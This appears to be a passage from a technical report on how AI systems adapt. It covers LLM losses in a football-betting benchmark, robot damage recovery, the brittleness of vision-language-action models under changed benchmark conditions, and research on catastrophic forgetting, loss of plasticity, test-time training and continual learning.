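Here *p* is the probability of winning and *r* is the profit on each pound staked if the bet wins. For a bet that pays a profit of £2 per pound and wins 40 per cent of the time, the formula recommends staking 10 per cent. If the true probability is only 30 per cent, the result is negative, so the right stake is nothing. A bettor who mistakes 30 per cent for 40 will keep putting a tenth of its money into a bet that loses on average. To make money in the long run, a bettor needs better forecasts than those implied by the odds.

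Each of five models played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. Each of the five models was on average less accurate than the bookmakers on the bets it placed. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (April 2026) reported that an earlier version covered eight systems. Grady and colleagues dropped three from the later results because those systems couldn't reliably complete a season.

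These models belong to the generation that scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so their losses don't conflict with Astra's success and can't be used to predict how Astra would bet.

Losing money at football betting is also poor evidence of brittleness in itself. The Premier League is one of the hardest betting markets to beat, and the bookmakers' margin of 5.3 per cent means that someone who bets at random loses about 5 pence in the pound. Grady and colleagues compared the models with two people, who each had a week to build a forecasting program. One had two years' experience with football models and made a profit of 5.1 per cent on 39 bets, although by his or her own probabilities there was a 38 per cent chance of a loss. The other was an AI researcher new to betting, who lost 4.3 per cent. The comparison covers only one season and one person of each kind, so luck could easily account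 for the difference between these results and GPT-5.4's. Grady and colleagues also claim that a forecasting method from the 1990s outperformed all the models, but in their own results it lost 15.4 per cent, more than GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6.

Betting a penny on each matchday would have beaten every model's average. The rules require at least one bet on each of the 120 matchdays but allow penny stakes, so a bettor starting with £220 could have lost at most £1.20, or about half a per cent. To choose this policy, a model only had to recognise that it couldn't beat the odds. One run of GPT-5.4 did so partway through the season and bet pennies from then on.

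Few other runs changed course so clearly, and their rarity is better evidence about flexibility than the losses are. Grady and colleagues classified the runs by how much they adapted during the season. Those that adapted fully lost 11.1 per cent on average, those that adapted partly lost 49.6 per cent, and those that didn't adapt lost 70 per cent. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of adapting, since several of the fully adaptive runs came from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were stronger in other ways too. The number of rigid runs is also uncertain, because Grady and colleagues write that most runs never updated their forecasting program after the season started, but their table lists seven out of 25.

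The models struggled with newly promoted teams in almost every run, and in 22 of the 25 runs they had no general method for handling them. Luton Town, for example, had last played in the top division in 1992, before the league data began, so a program trained on those data had no results for the team. In one run, GLM-5 recognised on the first matchday that its apparent advantage in Luton's match was an error, and it added a rule to skip Luton. But it kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United, which had been promoted at the same time. Opus 4.6 repeatedly noted that its program's forecast for a promoted team was implausible but followed it anyway.

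Opus may have had a reason for this. The season ended before the models' training did, so they might have remembered some results. Grady and colleagues had also threatened to ban any model that bet on intuition instead of a systematic strategy. GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, and then used its forecasting program as instructed. The threat may have discouraged sensible corrections as well as cheating. But models could still improve the program itself, and any results they remembered would have raised their returns.

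Lost memory is a less convincing explanation for poor results here than in ARC-AGI-3, because the models could save anything in files. Grady and colleagues also tried Opus 4.6 with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and gave it more than 30 research papers on forecasting and betting. Neither change improved its results. A checklist of good practice written by experts from betting funds did seem to help. Three runs with the checklist lost only 0.7 per cent on average, so the model could carry out better methods than the ones it chose for itself.

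Some models correctly identified their mistakes but repeated them. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three reviews of its losses and each time attributed them to the same two errors, assuming a fixed 25 per cent chance of a draw and overrating the home team. It went on betting without correcting either. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct program for the Kelly criterion but, after repeated errors in its commands, never used it to place a bet. That run ended when the model accidentally staked 98 per cent of its remaining money on Burnley's match against Luton.

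## Robots in new places and with damaged bodies

A robot's mistakes change what it has to deal with next. If its gripper misses a cup and knocks it over, the robot now has to pick up a cup lying on its side.

Many robot policies learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task by remote control, and a network learns to predict their commands from the camera images. Skilled operators seldom knock cups over, so their recordings contain few examples of picking up a cup that is lying on its side. A small error therefore takes the policy out of its training distribution, where it is more likely to make errors that take it further out, a problem researchers call compounding error.

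### How small errors grow

Suppose a policy goes wrong with probability ε at each step as long as the situation is familiar. After its first mistake it gets every later step wrong, because it never practised recovering. It is wrong at step *t* if the first mistake came at or before that step, so in a task of *T* steps

expected wrong steps = Σ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ], summed from *t* = 1 to *T*

The expected number of wrong steps is roughly ε*T*²/2 when ε*T* is small. With ε = 0.001, the policy gets about 5 steps wrong in a task of 100 steps and about 368 in a task of 1,000, so a task ten times as long has about 75 times as many wrong steps. If someone put everything back in place after each mistake, the expected numbers would be only 0.1 and 1.

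The ability to recover from mistakes greatly reduces the number of wrong steps. If the policy gets back on course with probability 0.1 at each step after a mistake, each mistake leads to ten wrong steps on average, and the 1,000-step task contains about 10 wrong steps instead of 368. But a policy has to be trained to recover, and flawless demonstrations don't provide that training.

Household tasks are long by this standard. Some of the household robots described below receive new target positions for their joints 50 times a second, which adds up to 30,000 in ten minutes. Most of these targets can be slightly wrong without doing harm, because a gripper that is a few millimetres off can still close around a cup. A real room also adds difficulties that a video game lacks. *X2Real* (2026) lists sensor noise, contact physics, control delays and the peculiarities of each machine.

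### Searching for a gait that still works

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully and colleagues gave a walking robot a way to recover from damage. Before any damage occurs, a program builds a map of thousands of behaviours, such as ways of walking, and predicts how well each will perform. A damaged robot then searches this map by trial and error, without first diagnosing the damage.

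The search repeats three steps, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) explains: select a promising gait, test it, and update the predictions. The update uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method in which the result for one gait also changes the predictions for similar gaits. Leaving out measurement noise, the prediction for a gait G after a first test of gait A is

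new prediction(G) = old prediction(G) + similarity(G, A) × [result(A) − old prediction(A)]

where similarity runs from 0 to 1. Say the map predicts 30 centimetres a second for gait A, but with a broken leg the robot manages only 5. Gait B, with a prediction of 29 and a similarity to A of 0.8, drops to 9. Gait C had a prediction of only 24, but its similarity to A is 0.1, so it drops only to 21.5 and now looks better than B. The robot can in this way arrive at a gait that hardly uses the broken leg, though nothing in its software represents the leg as broken. (The full procedure also takes into account how uncertain each prediction is.)

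Cully and colleagues report that their robots adapted in less than two minutes. As a robot adapts, it updates only its estimates of how well its stored gaits work, not the gaits themselves. The method's main limit is therefore that the robot can't find a gait that isn't already stored.

### Randomised simulation and memory

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained a five-fingered robot hand only in simulation and then had it solve a real cube. No simulation matches the real world exactly, since real fingers may be stickier or a real cube heavier. The team therefore varied the simulated conditions at random, and a program made them more varied and difficult as training went on.

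The policy also had a memory, which helps because no single way of turning the cube suits both a slippery and a sticky surface. Like the bandit player after its first few pulls, the policy can use the cube's last few movements to infer the current conditions. Akkaya and colleagues saw clear signs of such learning in the trained policies, a form of meta-learning that they hadn't programmed in. Random variation thus widens the training distribution and also rewards the policy for identifying the conditions it is in.

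Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, built a separate part for this for a four-legged robot. In simulation, the training program knows exactly how slippery the ground is and how much the robot is carrying. A base policy learns to walk using a compressed summary of these facts, *z*, along with the state of the joints. Nobody can supply *z* on a real hillside, so a second network, the adaptation module, estimates it from the robot's recent movements and commands:

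ẑ = module(recent states and actions)

next action = base policy(current state, previous action, ẑ)

The module trains in simulation, where the true *z* is known, by reducing the squared difference between *z* and its estimate ẑ. After training, if a foot slides further than it would on firm ground, the estimate moves towards "slippery" and the base policy changes how the robot walks, while the weights of both networks stay fixed.

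Kumar and colleagues' real robot walked on rocks, sand, pebbles, stairs and slippery ground, and through long vegetation, all with the same trained policy and no further training. But the module can only estimate kinds of change that affected *z* in simulation. Unless the simulation included missing legs, there is no reason to expect a sensible estimate after the robot loses one. Cully's robot, by contrast, could start searching its map after any damage.

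All three methods are now dated, and each was built around a narrow set of physical skills. Much of the research on robot arms has since moved to single policies that perform many tasks on request, and the question now is whether such a policy can handle a new room, object or instruction.

### From pictures and words to movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink", and outputs a short sequence of movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it on robot demonstrations. Because robot data are scarce, they hope the network can already recognise a plate and only has to learn how to pick one up.

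Developers commonly test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and many succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with the objects shifted by amounts too small to notice. A model could therefore score highly by memorising where everything is.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the LIBERO tasks in seven ways and tested ten models. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the models.

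| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
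| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Averaged over all ten models, moving the camera lowered success by 62 percentage points and changing the arm's starting pose by 60. Image noise lowered success by 40 points, a new layout or new lighting by about 30 each, reworded instructions by 25 and a new background by 23.

Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, but some of the camera changes were large, moving the camera to as much as twice its original distance or a long way around the scene. A person steering the arm through that camera might also struggle at first, but the study has no human scores for comparison. Some models also had a second camera on the arm's wrist, which the test left unchanged. With the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 60 per cent of trials, but a version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 17 per cent.

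π0's success rate fell from 94 to 7 per cent when the arm started with its joints at different angles, even though the objects, camera and instruction stayed the same. Compounding error would produce this result, since the arm starts outside the states in its demonstrations and the policy was never trained to return to them. But a policy that replayed a memorised movement would also fail, and success rates alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

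### When the instruction makes no difference

Fei and colleagues suspected that rewording had little effect because the models were hardly using the instructions. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate barely changed on the LIBERO tasks that involve picking out different objects, although it dropped considerably on the longest tasks. They then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero because the models tended to carry out the original task.

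This is the same kind of shortcut as the one learned when the coin was always at the end of the level. If a particular scene always comes with the same request in training, the network can ignore the words. Changing the wording of the request, or even the request itself, then has little effect on what the robot does.

Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour. A model that had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket did so even when the instruction was "xxx". When the researchers replaced the bottle with a tin of soup, the model picked up the soup, and when they took the bottle away, it closed its gripper on empty air. These demonstrations are weaker evidence than the tomato sauce test, because a person given a garbled request in a kitchen with one obvious job might do that job too, and the model had no way to ask what "xxx" meant. In the tomato sauce test, the sauce was on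 the table, so there was a right answer and the models missed it.

The models also relied on the position of objects. Fei and colleagues found that adding objects to the table had very little effect on several models, but moving the target object greatly reduced their performance. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when an object was more than about 0.2 of the simulator's length units from its usual place. The newer π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4. In one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded 38 per cent of the time, while the other two scored zero.

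Zhou and colleagues conclude that high LIBERO scores largely reflect memorisation. Their evidence supports this for moved objects and changed requests. They are less clear about reworded requests, describing the models as both severely sensitive to rewording and stable under it.

### A year of improvement

These results are a year old, and newer models do much better on the same test. The best existing model that Fei and colleagues tested on the full LIBERO-Plus benchmark scored 69.6 per cent. In October 2026, *RoboSeed* (2026) reported 80.0 per cent for a model called ABot-M0, with no additional training on the altered tasks. The model scored 96.8 per cent on the original tasks. In the same month, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8 per cent for its own model and about 86 per cent for π0.5. ΔWAM's model succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time when starting poses were changed, but changes of viewpoint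 and large rearrangements of objects remained difficult.

The 2025 collapse was therefore not inevitable for VLAs. It is harder to tell how far the improvement would extend to changes that LIBERO-Plus doesn't include, because the benchmark has been public for a year and developers can choose designs that do well on it.

Fei and colleagues also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more varied data, adding over 20,000 successful examples from a widely varied form of LIBERO. Its success rate rose from 56 to 93 per cent with moved cameras, but only from 22 to 30 per cent with changed starting poses. Training that helps a model cope with a changed view of the scene may do little to make its movements less brittle.

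### Trials in unfamiliar homes

In both 2025 perturbation studies, academic teams tested other people's models in simulation. The company Physical Intelligence ran the best-known trials in real homes, using its own models.

To train π0.5, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) collected about 400 hours of demonstrations by wheeled, two-armed robots in around 100 homes. These were a small part of the training data, and 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first phase came from other sources, including other kinds of robot, as well as pictures and text from the web. The team then tested robots in three homes that were not in the training data. The tasks were to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket.

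The researchers tried each task ten times per home and report consistent success. Their score is the share of steps completed, so a robot that puts half the dishes in the sink gets about 50 per cent. A LIBERO trial counts as a success only if the robot finishes the task, which makes the two scores hard to compare. The robots also had recurring problems: they struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles, their arms sometimes hid the spill they were supposed to wipe, and some kept opening and closing a drawer while putting things away.

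To measure the effect of variety, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version was trained on the same number of distinct examples, so a better score could not come from more data. They tested the versions in mock homes, where they could repeat conditions. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

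By that measure, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar homes had almost closed. But training across locations wasn't enough on its own. When the team left out the other data sources, performance was much worse, even for a model trained in the test homes.

A second experiment asked the robot to pick out particular objects and put them away. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's own summary, gives these success rates:

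| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without other robots' laboratory data | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The full model did better with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones, presumably because the unfamiliar ones were easier to grasp. Comparing the rows is therefore a better way to judge generalisation than comparing the columns. Web data made almost no difference for familiar objects but added 20 points for unfamiliar ones, as one would expect if the model had learned from the web what those objects look like.

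### New tasks and a different body

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence followed π0.5 with π*0.6, which used reinforcement learning to make robots faster and more reliable at real tasks. π0.7 followed in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained it partly on recordings of the earlier models' attempts, including failures. A policy can learn from these recordings what happens after a mistake, which expert demonstrations rarely show.

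Imitating failures could also make a policy worse, so the team labelled recordings with their speed, their quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is in use, they always prompt the model for quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry test, adding lower-quality recordings kept improving the model trained with the labels but could harm a model trained without them.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, using 14 sequences of three to six instructions each. It followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 did. They also tested whether it would follow instructions that contradicted its training recordings, in which robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub for dirty dishes. π0.7 did far better than the earlier models when told to do the reverse. This test is close to the tomato sauce test, but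 here the instructions did change what the robot did. The recordings only showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave. To move it back, π0.7 needed a second model that generates a picture of what the scene should look like after the next step.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports success rates that often exceeded 90 per cent on familiar tasks, but were between 60 and 80 per cent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. One new task was to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The robot completed part of this by itself after a few false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company's staff searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related data from another robot. They admit that with so much data it is hard to tell which tasks are really new, a difficulty researchers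 also have with large language models.

The clearest result comes from moving a task to a different robot body. The team had recorded shirt folding on small, light robot arms, but never on a pair of large industrial arms called UR5e. When π0.7 controlled the large arms, it folded shirts successfully 80 per cent of the time. Ten experienced operators, who were also folding shirts with the UR5e for the first time, succeeded in 80.6 per cent of attempts. Operators of the small arms usually tilted the gripper, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms.

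This comparison is unusually fair, because the people and the model had both practised the task on other robots and neither had tried it on this one. The large arms weren't entirely new to π0.7, though, since its training data included other tasks on them. The result also doesn't show that π0.7 could handle a damaged arm, because it was working with an intact body of a known type, whereas Cully's robot had to find out what its body could still do.

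### How both findings can be true

The training data explain much of the difference. In LIBERO the soup is always in nearly the same place, so a policy can succeed by learning that place. A policy can't do this across 104 locations, because the sink is in a different place in each kitchen. Ai and colleagues have some direct evidence for this explanation. π0.7 did much worse at new tasks without the most varied fifth of the robot data than without a random fifth.

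π0.5 complicates the picture because it appears on both sides. Its original training was broad, yet the version adapted to LIBERO succeeded only 38 per cent of the time when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects in one group of tasks. Further training on a narrow set of scenes may have taught it to rely on positions again. That can't be the whole story either, since π0.5 scored about 86 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, so the result also depends on which changes a benchmark includes.

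The home trials also did not test a change in camera position, which harmed performance the most in simulation. π0.5's robots have cameras mounted on their wrists and between their arms, so the cameras stay in the same place on the robot when a new home changes the room, furniture and objects. A robot that succeeds in an unfamiliar kitchen could therefore still fail if someone bends its camera mount.

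Independent tests in real rooms would help, but they are scarce. *RoboArena* (2025) proposes a network of separate evaluators who compare two policies at a time on real robots. *X2Real* notes that the number of available robots and rooms still limits the scale of such tests. *RoboDojo* (2026) offers a useful format in simulation. It runs each of 12 tasks 25 times under standard conditions and 25 times with random changes to the background, clutter, objects and lighting.

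Outside testers could settle the matter by taking two copies of one broadly trained model and training one of them further on a single kitchen. They would run both copies in that kitchen and in several unfamiliar ones, first normally and then with a shifted camera, an odd starting pose, a moved object and a changed request. Human operators working through the same cameras would provide the baseline. If only the copy with the extra training fails badly, narrow training is the cause, and developers can avoid the problem by keeping their data varied. If both copies fail badly when the camera moves but the human operators cope, the success in new homes depended on something that happened to be the same in all of them.

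## Learning that continues after training

A household robot can learn through in-context adaptation that a sticky drawer needs a harder pull. If somebody clears its memory, it will have to learn this again unless it has stored the lesson elsewhere.

An agent that stores everything as text soon has a lot to reread. If it writes a 100-word note after every task and rereads all its notes before the next one, it reads 99,900 words before its thousandth task and about 50 million words over all thousand tasks. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) derives that the notes grow in proportion to the number of tasks, but the total amount of reading can grow with the square of that number.

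A larger memory is only a partial solution, because models can overlook evidence in a long context, as *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) points out. Summaries take up less room but leave out details. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) cite a study by Zahn and Chana in which summarising a model's context lost 60 per cent of the facts. Notes can also go out of date or contradict one another as they accumulate, according to *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026).

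Knowledge in the weights adds no such computation, since a network does the same amount at each step however many examples it trained on. But it is hard to add new knowledge to the weights without damaging what they already contain.

### How a second task erases the first

Suppose a robot hand uses two weights, *a* and *b*, to decide how much extra force to apply to a cup:

extra force = *a* + *b* × full

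Here "full" is 1 for a full cup and 0 for an empty one, and both weights start at 0. The robot first trains only on full cups, which need 2 newtons of extra force. Both weights affect the force equally, so training raises each to 1. The robot then trains only on empty cups, which need no extra force. Only *a* affects the force for these, so training lowers it to 0 and leaves the other weight at 1. Full cups now get 1 newton instead of 2 and slip out of the hand.

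Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The network could have performed both tasks, since *a* = 0 and *b* = 2 would handle every cup. But nothing in the second task pushed *b* upwards, because all its cups were empty.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes several remedies. One is replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training. If the new training included a few full cups among the empty ones, the robot would find the solution that works for both. Another is to freeze the old weights and add separate ones for each new task, although the system must then recognise which set to use.

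Elastic weight consolidation needs no stored examples. It penalises changes to weights that mattered to earlier tasks. In the example, both weights mattered equally for full cups. If the penalty is the square of each weight's change, and counts as much as the squared error on empty cups, training ends with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1. The robot then squeezes empty cups too hard and still holds full ones too loosely. The survey cites experiments on the LIBERO robot tasks in which this method was worse than ordinary further training at both preserving old skills and learning new ones.

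### Networks that become worse at learning

A network that trains for a long time on changing tasks can also lose some of its ability to learn new ones, an effect researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in the Nature paper *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They paired the 1,000 categories of an ImageNet data set to make a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, a convolutional network trained on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. Between tasks, the researchers reset the output layer and kept the other weights.

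The tasks did not become harder, and each test covered only the current pair, so neither rising difficulty nor forgetting earlier tasks could explain a lasting decline. The network got up to 88 per cent of the test pictures right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The 2023 preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, reports a fall from 89 to 77 per cent. The result is an average over 30 runs, and the team saw a severe drop with many network designs and training settings.

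In another experiment, a larger network learned 100 categories of picture, five at a time, while still training on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories, so its earlier learning helped. After 40 categories the advantage disappeared, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than the network trained from scratch.

The team also trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, did well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every attempt. A reinforcement learner's behaviour determines which situations it trains on, so its training data keep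 changing even when the environment stays the same.

Part of the explanation is that some units, the small calculators that make up a network, stop responding. The usual type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. If this happens for every example, the training program gets no information about which way to adjust the unit's weights. In one of the tests, up to a quarter of the units had stopped responding after 800 tasks. The remaining units had become more alike, and the average weight had grown, which can slow training. These changes don't fully explain the loss, because a common technique called dropout made it worse without affecting any of them much.

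Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives the least useful units a fresh start. After each ordinary training update, it does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It adds 1 to the age of each unit and updates the unit's utility, a running estimate of how much the unit contributes to the next layer:

   utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

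2. It counts the units older than a set age, multiplies their number by a small replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
3. When the total exceeds 1, it picks the unit with the lowest utility among these older units and subtracts 1 from the total.
4. It gives this unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb the network's current answers. The unit's age and utility also return to zero, and its youth protects it from immediate replacement.

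With a replacement rate of 0.00001, a layer of 512 units replaces about one unit every 200 updates. This was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in the test with 100 categories. On the image pairs, the method outperformed all the other methods. For the ant, it also needed a slight penalty on large weights.

According to the paper's abstract, only methods that keep adding random variation preserve plasticity indefinitely. But in the test with image pairs, the penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, was enough by itself for the network to keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty worked less well in some of the other tests, so the claim may hold more generally, but the evidence is mixed.

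Continual backpropagation also doesn't solve catastrophic forgetting. It might make it worse, because a unit that is essential for an old task but inactive in the current one will have a low utility. The networks were also all small by current standards. Dohare and colleagues say that a systematic study of large language models would cost too much, and that loss of plasticity may not occur over a small number of tasks.

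### Training on the puzzle at hand

Test-time training avoids both problems by undoing its changes. It briefly trains a model on the few examples that come with a task, uses the altered model to answer, and then restores the original weights.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied test-time training to ARC, Chollet's original coloured-grid puzzles. If a puzzle comes with three solved pairs of grids, the program hides the answer to one pair and trains the model to predict it from the other two, then does the same with each of the others. It also rotates, reflects and recolours the grids to make up to 250 practice examples. The training adjusts only a small set of added weights. The model then solves several transformed versions of the real question, and the program chooses the most frequent answers.

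This raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights from 18.3 to 47.1 per cent on 400 public puzzles. Some of the gain may come from the voting, which the ordinary model evidently didn't use. Combined with another team's model and program-writing system, the method scored about 62 per cent, close to the human average of 60.2 per cent. The combination scored only 47.5 per cent on a hidden set of puzzles.

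The practice examples also contain human knowledge. In an experiment on 80 of the puzzles, leaving out the rotated, reflected and recoloured versions reduced the method's accuracy by more than half. The designers knew that such changes usually preserve a puzzle's logic, and this knowledge is, in Chollet's terms, a prior they supplied.

Small networks benefit as well. In a 2026 blog post, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, an independent researcher reports training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network scored 44 per cent after training on the solved pairs from all the test puzzles at once, but not on the answers to the test questions. When it trained on each puzzle separately, it scored 20 per cent. The difference suggests that the puzzles share ideas, so practice on one helps with another. The lower score is the better guide for a system that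 has to handle problems one at a time, as a robot does.

In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) measured the computing time needed to train separately on each puzzle. They tested two small networks, VARC and TRM, on 400 puzzles. With a low training budget, each puzzle took between one and a half and three minutes on a powerful graphics processor. A budget about 20 times larger raised the time to between 22 and 30 minutes, for a median gain of 6.1 percentage points with VARC and 5.4 with TRM. They ran each combination only once, but the larger budget helped in every comparison.

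Without any earlier training, VARC solved 35.5 per cent of the puzzles at its best setting, compared with 40 per cent with earlier training. In the untrained runs, it started each puzzle with random weights and usually had three solved pairs, plus altered copies of them, to learn from. So its success there can't come from memories of similar puzzles, although its design and the altered copies still contain the designers' knowledge. TRM scored only 19.6 per cent without earlier training.

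The leading entries in the 2025 ARC Prize contest also used test-time training. According to ARC Prize, the winner reached about 24 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles within the contest's computing limits. But a system that restores its original weights after every puzzle doesn't get better with experience, so later puzzles take as much training as the first.

### Language models that keep what they learn

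*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model retains new knowledge in its weights by teaching it 20 invented facts, one after another. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C, and a question about it was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The model could not look the facts up, so it had to answer from its weights.

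Researchers first trained a model to repeat each fact in two fixed formats. After the twentieth fact, it correctly answered only 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts. When they trained it on 24 varied examples of each fact, such as paraphrases, questions and consequences, it correctly answered 46 per cent.

To test whether varied practice fixes a fact more firmly in the weights, the team taught the model one fact, then ten more, and varied the training for each stage separately. The table shows the percentage of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly.

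| Training on the first fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied | 7.8 | 44.2 |

The training on later facts made a very large difference, while how the model learned the first fact had no clear effect. Repetitive training causes the damage, just as the robot's narrow practice with empty cups made it worse at gripping full ones.

A forgotten fact may still be in the weights. The team looked at 54 cases in which the model had learned a fact by repetition and later failed every question about it. Learning had raised the probability the model gave to a sentence stating the fact, and typically 69 per cent of that increase remained. The model had therefore kept most of what it had learned but could no longer use it to answer questions.

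Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) report better retention in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They show a model a demonstration in its prompt, then train the same model to behave that way without the demonstration. They say one model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at earlier ones. But when O'Neill and colleagues used related methods to teach facts, the model retained only 13 to 31 per cent, less than with direct training on varied examples. Skills may be easier to preserve than isolated facts that contradict what a model already knows.

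Another approach limits how many weights change. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) adds a large bank of memory slots to a model and updates only those most relevant to the new information. For the same amount of learning, the model forgot less than it did with ordinary training. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), also found little forgetting with this method, whereas retraining all the weights made a model much worse at school arithmetic.

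High retention scores can hide a decline in a model's ability to learn new material. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights learned six sets of 500 facts, rehearsing half of the earlier material each time. At the end, its score on each earlier set was between 94 and 119 per cent of its score when it first learned that set. But according to the paper, the model learned less from each new set as training went on. Retention scores don't measure this decline because they compare the model's final performance on each set only with its initial performance on the same set.

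Models can avoid interference between weights by keeping what they learn in external notes. Tablan and colleagues gave language models four attempts at each of 97 banking tasks, all conversations with a simulated customer. The models could already search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, the model was told whether it had succeeded and wrote a rule to use in future attempts. Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often with these notes as without them, and 2.6 times as often when it was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With such corrections, the success rate of the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent.

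In the version without corrections, Mistral repeated a success on its next attempt 88 per cent of the time. These figures come from a company testing its own memory product, and the repeated tasks were identical. A model given the correct actions can mostly copy them, so the larger gain is little evidence of how it would handle new problems. The smaller gain is more interesting because the model had to work out the lesson from a single verdict.

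### Whether notes can do the work of learning

Dohare and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue against the usual separation of training from use. Markets, human preferences and many other things keep changing, and natural learners adapt. To add substantial new data to a language model, developers usually train another network from scratch, which may cost millions of dollars. The researchers conclude that deep-learning systems would be much more powerful if they could learn continually.

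The argument can extend from how useful such systems would be to whether they are intelligent. If intelligence means getting better at dealing with the world by acting and observing the results, a system that can't learn from its own experience lacks what matters in intelligence, however much its developers taught it. Its training data can't contain the results of actions it has not yet taken.

One argument against the need for continual weight updates is that long context, notes and frequent retraining may together achieve the same result. GPT-6 Astra, with its weights fixed, learned from its own actions in ARC-AGI-3 by keeping notes. Periodic retraining can then move such lessons into the weights, and starting from a fresh network avoids catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity.

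The two kinds of learning are also less distinct mathematically than they seem. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) shows that the effect of a transformer's stored context can be written exactly as a change to its weights, with the size of the change depending on the question. If so, whether a system is intelligent depends on how much experience it can store, how long it can keep it, and how well it can use it, not just on where the experience is stored.

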